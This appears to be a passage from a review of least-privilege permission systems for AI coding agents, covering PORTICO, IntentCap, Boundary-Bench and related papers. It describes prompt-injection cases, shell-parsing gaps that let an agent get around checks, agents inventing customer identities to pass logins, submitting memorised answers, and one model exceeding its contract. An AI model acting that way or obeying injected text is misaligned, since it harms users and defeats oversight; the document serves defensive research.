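A few runs suggest that stronger models sometimes need limits too. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted three tasks with full access, and GPT-5.5 went outside the contract in two of them. Three tasks are far too few to rank the models.

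PORTICO's limits also stopped some legitimate work. On tasks that often needed extra files, the agent finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 in the ordinary sandbox.

### When the contract is wrong or a call goes around it

PORTICO works only as well as its contract is written. Santos-Grueiro changed the timeout contract in three ways. Without the rule for the serialization file, the agent couldn't do that part of the work. When the initial access included the file, the agent had access to it for the whole task without needing a grant. When the contract wrongly listed a forbidden note as something the agent could request, PORTICO granted access to it.

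Every action also has to go through PORTICO. The public version is an MCP server and, like Container Use, doesn't remove the agent's own shell. An agent that kept its shell could edit the serialization file after the grant closed, and PORTICO would have no record of the edit.

A similar gap can arise when PORTICO approves an edit just before a grant closes, because the edit may happen just afterwards. The experiments avoided this by handling one request at a time. A product that handles several at once would have to check the handle again immediately before each effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses the wider problem of agents that make lasting changes using an approval or token that is no longer valid.

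### A shell command can do more than its text shows

PORTICO also has to determine what an action will do before allowing it. This is easy for `read_file`, which takes one path and reads one file. For a shell command, PORTICO identifies the files, network destinations and type of command where it can. It refuses commands it can't classify unless someone explicitly approves them.

Santos-Grueiro checked this method only on commands that came up in the experiments and makes no claim about shell commands in general. Some commands, including `git push`, are banned outright, so the developer in the worked example would have to change that rule before her agent could push its branch.

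A command's text often doesn't determine its effects. The command `./build.sh` runs whatever the file contains at that moment, and a file name may be a link to something else. *ParseGap* (2026) examined eight coding agents in production use, including Codex and Gemini, and found that all eight pass approved command text to a system shell. If the shell interprets the text differently from the agent's checker, it may do something nobody approved. *ParseGap* assumes an attacker controls the project's scripts and links, which is realistic for an agent working on a stranger's code.

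The timeout task has this weakness even without unusual shell syntax. The contract lets the agent edit `tests/test_api.py` and run it. A hijacked agent could add a line to the test that opens `notes/packaging.md`, and PORTICO would presumably allow this because the edit and the test run are both permitted. A sandbox that allows access to the whole project folder wouldn't stop this either, because the note is in that folder.

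In Li and colleagues' terms, PORTICO checks each tool call, while the operating system can check every process a call starts. Given this limit, Santos-Grueiro sensibly presents PORTICO as an addition to a sandbox. But the sandbox could stop the modified test only if its file permissions changed with each grant.

### Who writes the contract

In the experiments, the contracts were ready before any model ran. Eight templates covered all 70 tasks in the collection, and in a test on held-out tasks, templates recovered 35 of 36 contract structures. This result is encouraging for repeated work, but the held-out tasks came from the same collection. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long a contract takes to write or review, or whether two people would write the same one.

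*AgentCap* (2026) describes another system for checking agents' actions and takes a similar approach. Its policies come from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and its developers finalized them before testing, so nobody could adjust a policy to improve the results. The tests don't show how well a busy developer would write a policy for a task she has just thought of.

Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents. They would count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. By that standard, PORTICO lacks an important figure, the time spent writing contracts.

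*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tests whether a model can write the contract itself, using AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic terminal tasks. The model gets an instruction and a terminal environment and must state which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and automated checks test whether the agent can do the task and whether attacks succeed.

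Tu and Tu (2026) report in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* that even frontier models tested on AuthBench withhold access a task needs and grant access it doesn't. Telling a model to be stricter would therefore probably reduce the unneeded grants but also block more of the access the task needs. A model that makes both errors could leave the developer with a contract that blocks her work and still exposes her secrets.

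Tu and Tu tried to train better judgement into a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. On their own test tasks, the share of attempts in which it finished the job but used more authority than it needed fell from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent in the best of three training runs. On an outside benchmark, ToolPrivBench, the model used excessive privileges in 45.2 per cent of cases before training and 45.0 per cent after. Further training on tasks modelled on that benchmark reduced this to 38 per cent. Tu and Tu conclude that such training can't replace permission checks and sandboxes.

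Another option is to test a list of permissions by removing items. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, do this for the instruction files that coding agents read in a project, such as `AGENTS.md`. Their system runs a task with all the permissions the file requests, then repeats it from the same starting point with one permission removed. If the code passes the same tests both times, the task didn't need that permission, and the system flags the file as suspicious.

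It flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and three of 85 harmless ones, averaging 44 seconds and $0.22 per file. The same method could presumably trim a task contract that grants too many permissions, if the project already had good tests. But removing permissions one at a time can give misleading results. If an agent can do its job with either of two tools, the task still succeeds when only one is removed but fails when both are.

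### Letting a model draft and a fixed program decide

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that also has a model write the permissions. The model drafts a short-lived permission called a lease, but a conventional program with fixed rules accepts or rejects it before the action takes effect.

The PORTICO paper's example is a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create an issue in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in one PDF tells the agent to create the issue in the attacker's repository instead. The agent is allowed to create issues, so a list of permitted tools won't block this.

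IntentCap blocks the attack by controlling which source may fill in each part of a lease.

| Source | What it may supply | In the PDF task |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Goal, selected objects, destinations and approvals | The two PDFs and the repository `org/proj` |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Extract, save and report |
| Tool descriptions | The form of a call and the scope of its credentials | How to call `create_issue` |
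| Results and file contents | Observed values | The numbers in the tables |

The checker accepts the repository name only if the lease points to where it appears in the user's request. The attacker's repository doesn't appear in the request, so the checker rejects the lease. A valid lease covers one issue and expires after one use, whereas a PORTICO grant can last as long as the agent keeps its tests failing. The PDFs may still supply text for the body of the issue, so an injection could put something false or offensive there.

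Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted none that it should have blocked. It also covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate test. To test whether separating the sources mattered, they treated all four sources as one trusted source. The checker then accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events that it should have refused (94 per cent).

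That comparison supports the central idea well. The results are weaker evidence of how the defence would hold up against a determined attacker, because replayed events can't adapt to it. Zheng and colleagues leave attacks on the drafting and labelling steps to future work, along with the success rate of complete attacks and the delay that the checks add.

A checker like this also solves only part of the problem that AuthBench found. It stops a draft from exceeding what the user authorised, but it can't add access that the model left out. It may also miss unneeded access that falls within the user's authorisation. For instance, the developer's request to fix a failing test doesn't name the files involved. If she selected the whole project to be safe, a draft could include files the fix doesn't need without exceeding her authorisation.

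*PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, relies even more on the user's words. Submitting a task authorises only the operations the task implies. A request to send Bob $100 permits only that transfer, whereas current systems often let an agent make transfers in general. Surapani and colleagues warn that the operations a task implies can be unclear, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

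Requests such as "read this file and follow the instructions" are particularly difficult because they don't specify what the agent will do. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a set of 100 tasks for testing PAuth. The set is also called AuthBench, but it is unrelated to the AuthBench above. It pairs vague requests with versions that spell out the operations, and PAuth is supposed to block the calls that come from the vague ones. Many requests to coding agents are closer to the vague kind, because it isn't clear which files need changing until the agent has looked for the bug.

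## Boundary-Bench: what restricted access costs

PORTICO's limits stopped some legitimate work, but those tasks were chosen because they needed extra files. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) used an established benchmark to measure the drawbacks of restricting access. They ran twelve models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the command-line benchmark that Anthropic had used to test the effect of memory limits.

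The researchers work at Accomplish AI and call their test Boundary-Bench. They paired each model with one harness: Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex for OpenAI's, Grok Build for xAI's Grok 4.5, and Terminus-2 for the other four. Each pairing attempted every task three times at each of three levels of access, for a total of 9,612 scored runs.

### Three levels of access

| Level | User account | Network | Files the agent can change |
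|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Root | Any address | All |
| Non-root | An ordinary user who can't become root | Almost any address | Those an ordinary user can change |
| Strict | The same, with further limits on gaining privileges | 205 domains, plus the model's provider | The working folder, temporary folders and the harness's own folders |

Davidovich and colleagues call the strict level "NIST-derived high" because its restrictions correspond to controls in a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They don't claim that the level complies with the catalogue.

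Linux enforced all of this beneath the harness. A firewall rule rejected traffic from the agent's account unless it went through a proxy, which the agent couldn't change because root owned it. Read-only mounts protected the system folders, and a kernel setting stopped any program the agent started from gaining extra privileges. These were per-process checks, unlike the path check in Gemini CLI's file tool. Before each run, test programs tried to get past the restrictions. If one succeeded, the researchers discarded the run and started again, whereas GitLab's default would have continued with a warning.

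The researchers didn't tell the agents about the policy. An agent that tried to contact a forbidden domain received an HTTP 403 error, and one that tried to write to a protected folder received the usual Linux error for a read-only disk.

### Lost success and higher bills

All twelve pairings succeeded less often at the strict level than at the open one, and all twelve cost more. The paper measures the two changes as follows:

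`change in success = strict success rate − open success rate`

`change in cost = 100 × (strict cost − open cost) ÷ open cost`

Claude Sonnet 5 passed 73.4 per cent of its 267 runs with open access and 55.1 per cent at the strict level, a drop of 18.3 percentage points, or 49 runs. Its cost rose by 21.4 per cent.

Grok 4.5 lost only 7.1 points, but its cost for one pass through the 89 tasks rose 167.3 per cent, from $46.20 to $123.49. It was still cheaper than Sonnet 5, which cost $138.21 at the strict level, and it completed more of the tasks.

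Most of the drop in success came when the agents lost root access. The average success rate across the twelve pairings was 73.7 per cent with open access, 61.4 per cent at the non-root level and 59.4 per cent at the strict level. The strict level's domain list, read-only folders and extra privilege limits together lowered the rate by only about two more points. They might have lowered it more if the agents had still had root access, since an ordinary user already can't write to most system folders. The study added all three restrictions at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

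### Seven tasks the policy made impossible

A restriction can make a task harder or impossible, and a failure on an impossible task is not evidence about the model. To find which tasks were still possible, Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's official solution at the strict level, and it still passed on 50 tasks. For another 32, they wrote their own solutions, which stayed within the restrictions, for instance by installing a package in the working folder instead of system-wide.

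The remaining seven tasks require something the policy forbids. Six involve writing to a protected location, such as installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh requires a count based on a dataset from Hugging Face, whose domain isn't on the list. The grader checked only the number, so agents still passed this task 13 times by submitting the expected one, which they may have memorised in training.

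The table compares losses on all 89 tasks with losses on the 82 solvable ones. The changes come from the study's success rates and costs for each pairing.

| Model | Points lost, 89 tasks | Points lost, 82 tasks | Cost rise, 89 tasks | Cost rise, 82 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 167% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7 | 3.2 | 29% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 19% | 11% |
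| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 33% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.3 | 6.1 | 35% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.7 | 9.7 | 23% | 24% |
| MiniMax M3 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 36% | 5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 16.5 | 11.8 | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.0 | 12.2 | 16% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 47% | 20% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.6 | 13.0 | 31% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.3 | 13.5 | 21% | 20% |

Grok 4.5's cost changes most. At the strict level, it spent about $48 of its $123 on the seven impossible tasks, compared with $1.28 with open access. Those tasks account for about 60 per cent of its extra cost, so the paper's most striking figure mostly reflects how long Grok 4.5 kept trying tasks it couldn't complete. A company that gave agents such tasks would pay that bill, but it could avoid much of it by checking the tasks first.

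The study gives no confidence intervals for these changes, and a pairing's success rate at a given level varied across its three repetitions with a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points. The difference between Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 is therefore not meaningful, but the difference between Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 is probably real. The row for Claude Fable 5 combines results from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety system passed 30 per cent of Fable 5's requests to Opus 4.8.

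### Graders that looked in the wrong place

Some agents were marked as failing on work they had done. One task requires agents to build the database program SQLite so that other programs can find it by name. At the strict level, agents built it in their working folder, as the task specified, and made it available from there. The grader searched only the folders on root's PATH and failed all 36 runs. When Davidovich and colleagues changed the grader to check the working folder too, 80.6 per cent passed, compared with 97.2 per cent under open access.

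They repaired five graders in this way. Each repair only added a place for the grader to check, and they used the same repaired grader at every level. The success rate rose from zero to 19.4 per cent on one other task and stayed the same on three.

One of those three needs a statistics package for the language R. The agents installed the package and nearly always got the right answers, but they specified its location only in their own script. The grader opened a new R session, which couldn't find the package, so every run failed. This failure was fair, because a colleague who opened R would have had the same problem.

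The per-model figures above predate the repairs. In those figures, the pairings lost an average of 14.3 points on all 89 tasks and 8.6 points on the 82 solvable ones. The paper reports an average loss of 7.4 points on those 82 tasks, from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent, and the repaired graders appear to account for the smaller loss. About half of the 14.3-point loss therefore came from impossible tasks and faulty grading.

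### What agents did after a denial

The agents rarely gave up early. On the 82 solvable tasks, timeouts rose from 12.0 per cent of runs with open access to 16.4 per cent at the strict level. Wrong solutions rose from 12.8 to 15.5 per cent, and early stops only from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent. The models in Terminus-2 accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while those in Codex mostly produced wrong solutions within the time limit.

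Davidovich and colleagues call this "grinding rather than surrender", but their categories depend only on how long a run lasted. A failed run counts as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth for its task, and as a wrong solution if it ended later but within the time limit. An agent that tried several routes for twenty minutes and then correctly reported that the network was blocked would probably count as a wrong solution. A developer would much prefer that report to a broken program, but the figures don't separate the two.

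The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna attempt two tasks 100 times each at the strict level, read those 200 runs closely, and compared the results with 100 open runs of each task. The model's success rate stayed at about 84 per cent on compiling a program called CompCert, but fell from 90 to 29 per cent on training an image classifier. The typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks. In nearly all cases, the extra money went on workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code because the agent couldn't install the ready-made version.

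How often agents retried depended on the kind of denial. Runs that hit a blocked domain averaged 10.5 network denials, and one reached 171. Some of these came from package installers, which retry failed downloads automatically. The researchers found no repeated attempts after errors that look final, such as a read-only disk error. A 403 from a proxy, however, looks like a server fault that might go away.

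Restricting access also hurt performance more on tasks where it broke the official solution. On those 32 tasks, success fell by nearly 16 points and cost was about 2.6 times as high. On the 50 tasks where the official solution still worked, success fell by only two points, which could be chance, and cost rose by 14 per cent. Before restricting an agent, a team can run its own build and test scripts under the new limits. If those scripts fail, the agent will probably struggle too.

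### The same models in each other's harnesses

The researchers ran Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in both Grok Build and Codex to find out whether the model or its harness determined the cost.

| Pairing | Success, open | Success, strict | Cost, open | Cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
| Grok 4.5 in Codex | 76.8% | 62.9% | $61.69 | $122.32 |
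| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build | 34.5% | 25.5% | $12.85 | $10.26 |

Grok 4.5 was the more expensive model in both harnesses. But it lost 13.9 points in Codex, almost twice as many as in Grok Build, so its small loss in the main results depends on both the model and the harness.

Luna lost about a quarter of its successes in both Grok Build and Codex. The drop was 9 points in Grok Build and 18 in Codex because Luna had fewer successes to lose in Grok Build. Luna's cost in Grok Build also fell at the strict level, the only exception to the pattern that restrictions made agents more expensive.

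### What the restrictions were for

Boundary-Bench measures how much restrictions hinder agents, but it doesn't measure what harm they prevent. The strict level was also weaker than it sounds because it stopped agents from changing most files but added no limits on reading them. Its list of allowed domains also included GitHub, where the Nx script uploaded its victims' secrets.

The open level doesn't represent the developer's laptop either, where her agent runs as an ordinary user with access to the tools she has already installed. In Boundary-Bench, the agent ran as root in a fresh container and could install whatever was missing. The study therefore compares a loosely restricted container with a tightly restricted one. Many of the official solutions broke because they installed system packages as root, so an image that already contained those packages would probably have avoided much of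 the performance loss.

CaMeL and Progent, two 2025 systems that check individual tool calls, have results for both security and usefulness. In CaMeL, a model writes a program from the user's request before the model sees any outside text. CaMeL then tracks where each piece of data came from to decide whether to allow a call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) presents these checks as a complement to a sandbox.

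Davidovich and colleagues summarise CaMeL's 2025 results as a loss of several points in task success and 2.8 times as many tokens. Those results also depended on someone first documenting the format of every tool's replies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the model needs this documentation because it has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the reply first.

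*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller loss. In Progent, a model writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and a fixed program enforces them. The model can tighten the rules during the task but needs approval to loosen them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted prompt injections, attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without Progent and 1.0 per cent with it, and the agent remained about as useful.

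Progent is slower, though. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested GPT-4o, the average task took 13.25 seconds, of which the agent used 4.50. Updating the rules took most of the rest. With rules written at the start and never revised, the agent that used the chat program Slack completed 61.9 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent when the rules were updated. The tests of manual approval also assume a user who rejects dangerous requests, which is optimistic given how people treat permission prompts.

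These results come from older models and office tools, so they can't be ranked against Boundary-Bench's. They also don't establish that checking tool calls generally has little effect on task completion. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The checks caught up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings fewer than 5 per cent of runs completed the task without breaking a rule. The agents often invented a customer's identity to get past a login step.

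### Would it help to tell the agent its limits?

Agents in Boundary-Bench might have avoided some of their work if they had known the access policy from the start. An agent that knew `/usr/local/bin` was read-only could have reported within a minute that it couldn't install a program there, and one with the domain list could have gone straight to a permitted server. Some extra work would remain, because an agent that knows it can't install a package still has to build a substitute. Davidovich and colleagues did not repeat their runs with the policy in the prompt, so nobody knows how much this would reduce the work.

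Cursor has tried something close to this in its own product, as *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026) describes. Cursor first added the sandbox's limits, and how to request more access, to the description of the shell tool. Agents still repeated blocked commands without requesting more access. Cursor then changed the result of each failed command to show which restriction was responsible and sometimes to suggest asking for more access. Betts and colleagues report that agents recovered much better and that scores on Cursor's internal benchmark "improved significantly", but they give no figures. If agents ask for more access more often, users have more prompts to answer.

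*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes showing the agent a price for each permission while it plans. In its example, an agent fixing a build pays 1.5 units a minute to read the code and 14 to both read and change it. It reads for six minutes, then takes write access for another six, and pays 93 units in total. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes at the initial price of 12 units a minute would have cost 240. The numbers are illustrative, and it is not yet known whether a model would respond to such prices.

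*MetaPermit* (2026) reports that a full explanation after a denial helped agents recover, based on 70 test cases with one model. A bare "Tool call denied" helped very little, since agents completed 52.9 per cent of the tasks with that message and 50.0 per cent with no message.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports a larger test with five models. Explaining each denial reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents also met the missing requirement and repeated the call successfully after 9.1 per cent of denied actions, up from 5.5 per cent. Task success rose only from 68.9 to 70.9 per cent, which could easily be chance. Explanations therefore seem to prevent wasted attempts more reliably than they improve task success.
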